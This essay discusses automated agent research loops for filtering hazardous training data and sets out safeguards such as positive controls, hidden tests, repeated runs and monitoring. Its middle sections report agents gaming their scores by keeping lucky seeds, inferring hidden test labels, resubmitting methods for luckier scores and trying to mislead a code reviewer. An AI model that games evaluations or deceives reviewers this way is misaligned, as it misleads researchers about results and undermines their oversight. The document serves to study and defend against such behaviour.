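Agents have done very well on research problems where scores clearly distinguished good ideas from bad ones. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's unreliable labels. The score was how much of the gap the trained model closed between the weak model's performance and what the strong model could achieve with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97% within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

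The researchers chose a weak model that performed better than chance and a strong one that performed much better still, so that the agents would have something to measure. This is the same precaution as checking the unfiltered model's headroom before testing a filter.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also checked for floors and ceilings. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten safety problems, including deception and flattery of the user, and let them design training methods for models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They used a benchmark only if the original model scored between 0.05 and 0.9 out of 1, because a score near zero might mean that the model lacked the ability the test required. For all ten problems, models trained with the top method did better than the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

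The agents compared well with people. Anthropic reports that in one run on deception, Claude made more than 150 attempts and closed 82% of the gap to a perfect score, while methods from six experienced researchers closed 20% on average. The comparison favours the agents, since the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also point out that the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. But the agents' results on unseen tests make it unlikely that luck explains most of the improvement.

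#### How the agents exploited their scores

Both groups caught agents improving scores without improving the method. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, agents trained models with many random seeds, kept the model that scored best by luck and built the next generation from it. Some agents used patterns in the data that revealed the right answers, and others worked out hidden test labels by watching how their scores changed. The researchers had predicted none of this. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

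Chen, Wen and Kirchner had a monitor read the record of all 1,601 methods and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%, with some cases involving more than one kind. In 26, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten involved training data that imitated the benchmark, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer that approved the code. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

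Lucky resubmissions would be a more serious problem in a removal loop with little headroom. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's experiments, real improvements were large enough for good methods to outscore lucky ones. If the unfiltered model's score can fall by only one point and luck contributes nearly four, resubmitting a useless filter works better than designing a good one.

### Safeguards for a removal loop

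A loop has one advantage over a human search, which is that it can record every attempt automatically, so a researcher knows whether a result is the best of 5 or of 500 and can correct for it. People rarely publish their failures in that detail. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also had each agent describe its method in writing before seeing any result, and their system kept that text unchanged, so the agent couldn't invent a new rationale afterwards. With the right controls added, a loop's results on removal could deserve a fair amount of trust.

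The most important addition is a positive control in every round. Alongside the candidates, the researcher would train a model on data filtered strictly enough to be certain of removing the subject, however much harmless text is also deleted. With specialist papers, this could mean leaving out the entire collection. The researcher would also train a new model on unfiltered data and another on data with the same amount of text removed at random. If the strictly filtered model doesn't score clearly lower than the other two, the round can't show whether any filter works, and the agent should receive no scores from it. In the example with a true score of 26%, this rule would probably have stopped the search in the first round.

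The control has to be run with the same settings as the candidates. If the agent can change the model size, the amount of training or the learning rate, a control from an earlier round may no longer apply. It is simpler to let the agent change only the filter, as Kang and colleagues did with their data sets. The agent should not be able to edit the training or scoring code.

The second safeguard is a hidden test. Chen, Wen and Kirchner kept theirs under a separate user account that the agents couldn't read. Because they used it to choose among the leading methods, they then needed another test that they hadn't used for selection, and they chose a series of simulated conversations. A removal loop would need the same arrangement. The agent could see text loss on one set of hazardous papers, while the researcher kept back another set and some questions to test the leading methods. Wen and colleagues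 recommend testing on new data sets, because some of the shortcuts their agents found still worked on test data from a different source.

Repeated runs reduce the error that comes from luck in training. Suppose the researcher takes the ten best of the 100 filters, trains five new models with each, and scores them on 868 new questions. If the errors are still independent, each filter's average has an error of about 0.7 points, and the best of ten useless filters will look only about one point better than it is. The researcher could ignore that error if the unfiltered model had 15 points of headroom, but not if it had only one point.

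Repeated runs have to vary everything that could produce a lucky result. Meng and colleagues trained four models for each program, but all four learned from the same random sample of the selected documents. Averaging their scores therefore reduced the effect of the training seed but not the effect of which documents were sampled. An agent would have the same problem if it tested a filter several times on one small part of the corpus that happened to contain little hazardous text.

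Monitoring the agent can also help, but it is less reliable than the other measures. The 39 cases of cheating are only those the monitor caught, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A hidden test and a positive control protect against both cheating and honest mistakes, even when nobody notices them.

#### Confirming the result on a larger model

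The last safeguard is to train a larger model with the winning filter, because rankings can change with model size. Meng and colleagues' agents found one data-selection program by minimising prediction error at 125 million parameters. It beat a random selection of documents at that size but was very slightly worse at 897 million. Another program, found using scores on a set of tasks, had a higher prediction error than random selection at 125 million parameters but a lower one at 537 million and 897 million. Choosing by prediction error on the smallest models would therefore have discarded the program that did better at 897 million. At 1.3 billion, neither program beat random selection.

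Their figures also allow a rough estimate of the compute needed. Testing 200 programs with four ten-minute runs each would take about 133 GPU hours. Their 1.3-billion-parameter models had 11 times as many parameters as the smallest ones and trained on 14 times as many tokens. Compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so one larger run would need about 150 times as much compute as a ten-minute run, or 25 GPU hours. Confirming one filter with three filtered and three unfiltered models would therefore take about 150 GPU hours, slightly more than the whole search.

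Testing on the hazardous subject itself would take far more compute than the search. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 15,600 GPU hours for each 6.9-billion-parameter model, so training one filtered and one unfiltered model would take more than 200 times as much. The pair would still take only about a fiftieth of the compute needed to train a model of that size for each of 100 filters. A developer planning a much larger model would probably have enough compute for the pair, but most academic groups would not.

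Wang and colleagues found that minor changes in how small models are trained can change the ranking of data sets, so it would be sensible to confirm two or three different finalists if the budget allows. The larger unfiltered model must also have enough headroom, or the confirmation will have the same floor effect as the search. The agent shouldn't receive the result as another score to improve. If it does, the larger model becomes part of the search, and the researcher will need a new test to confirm whatever the agent proposes next.
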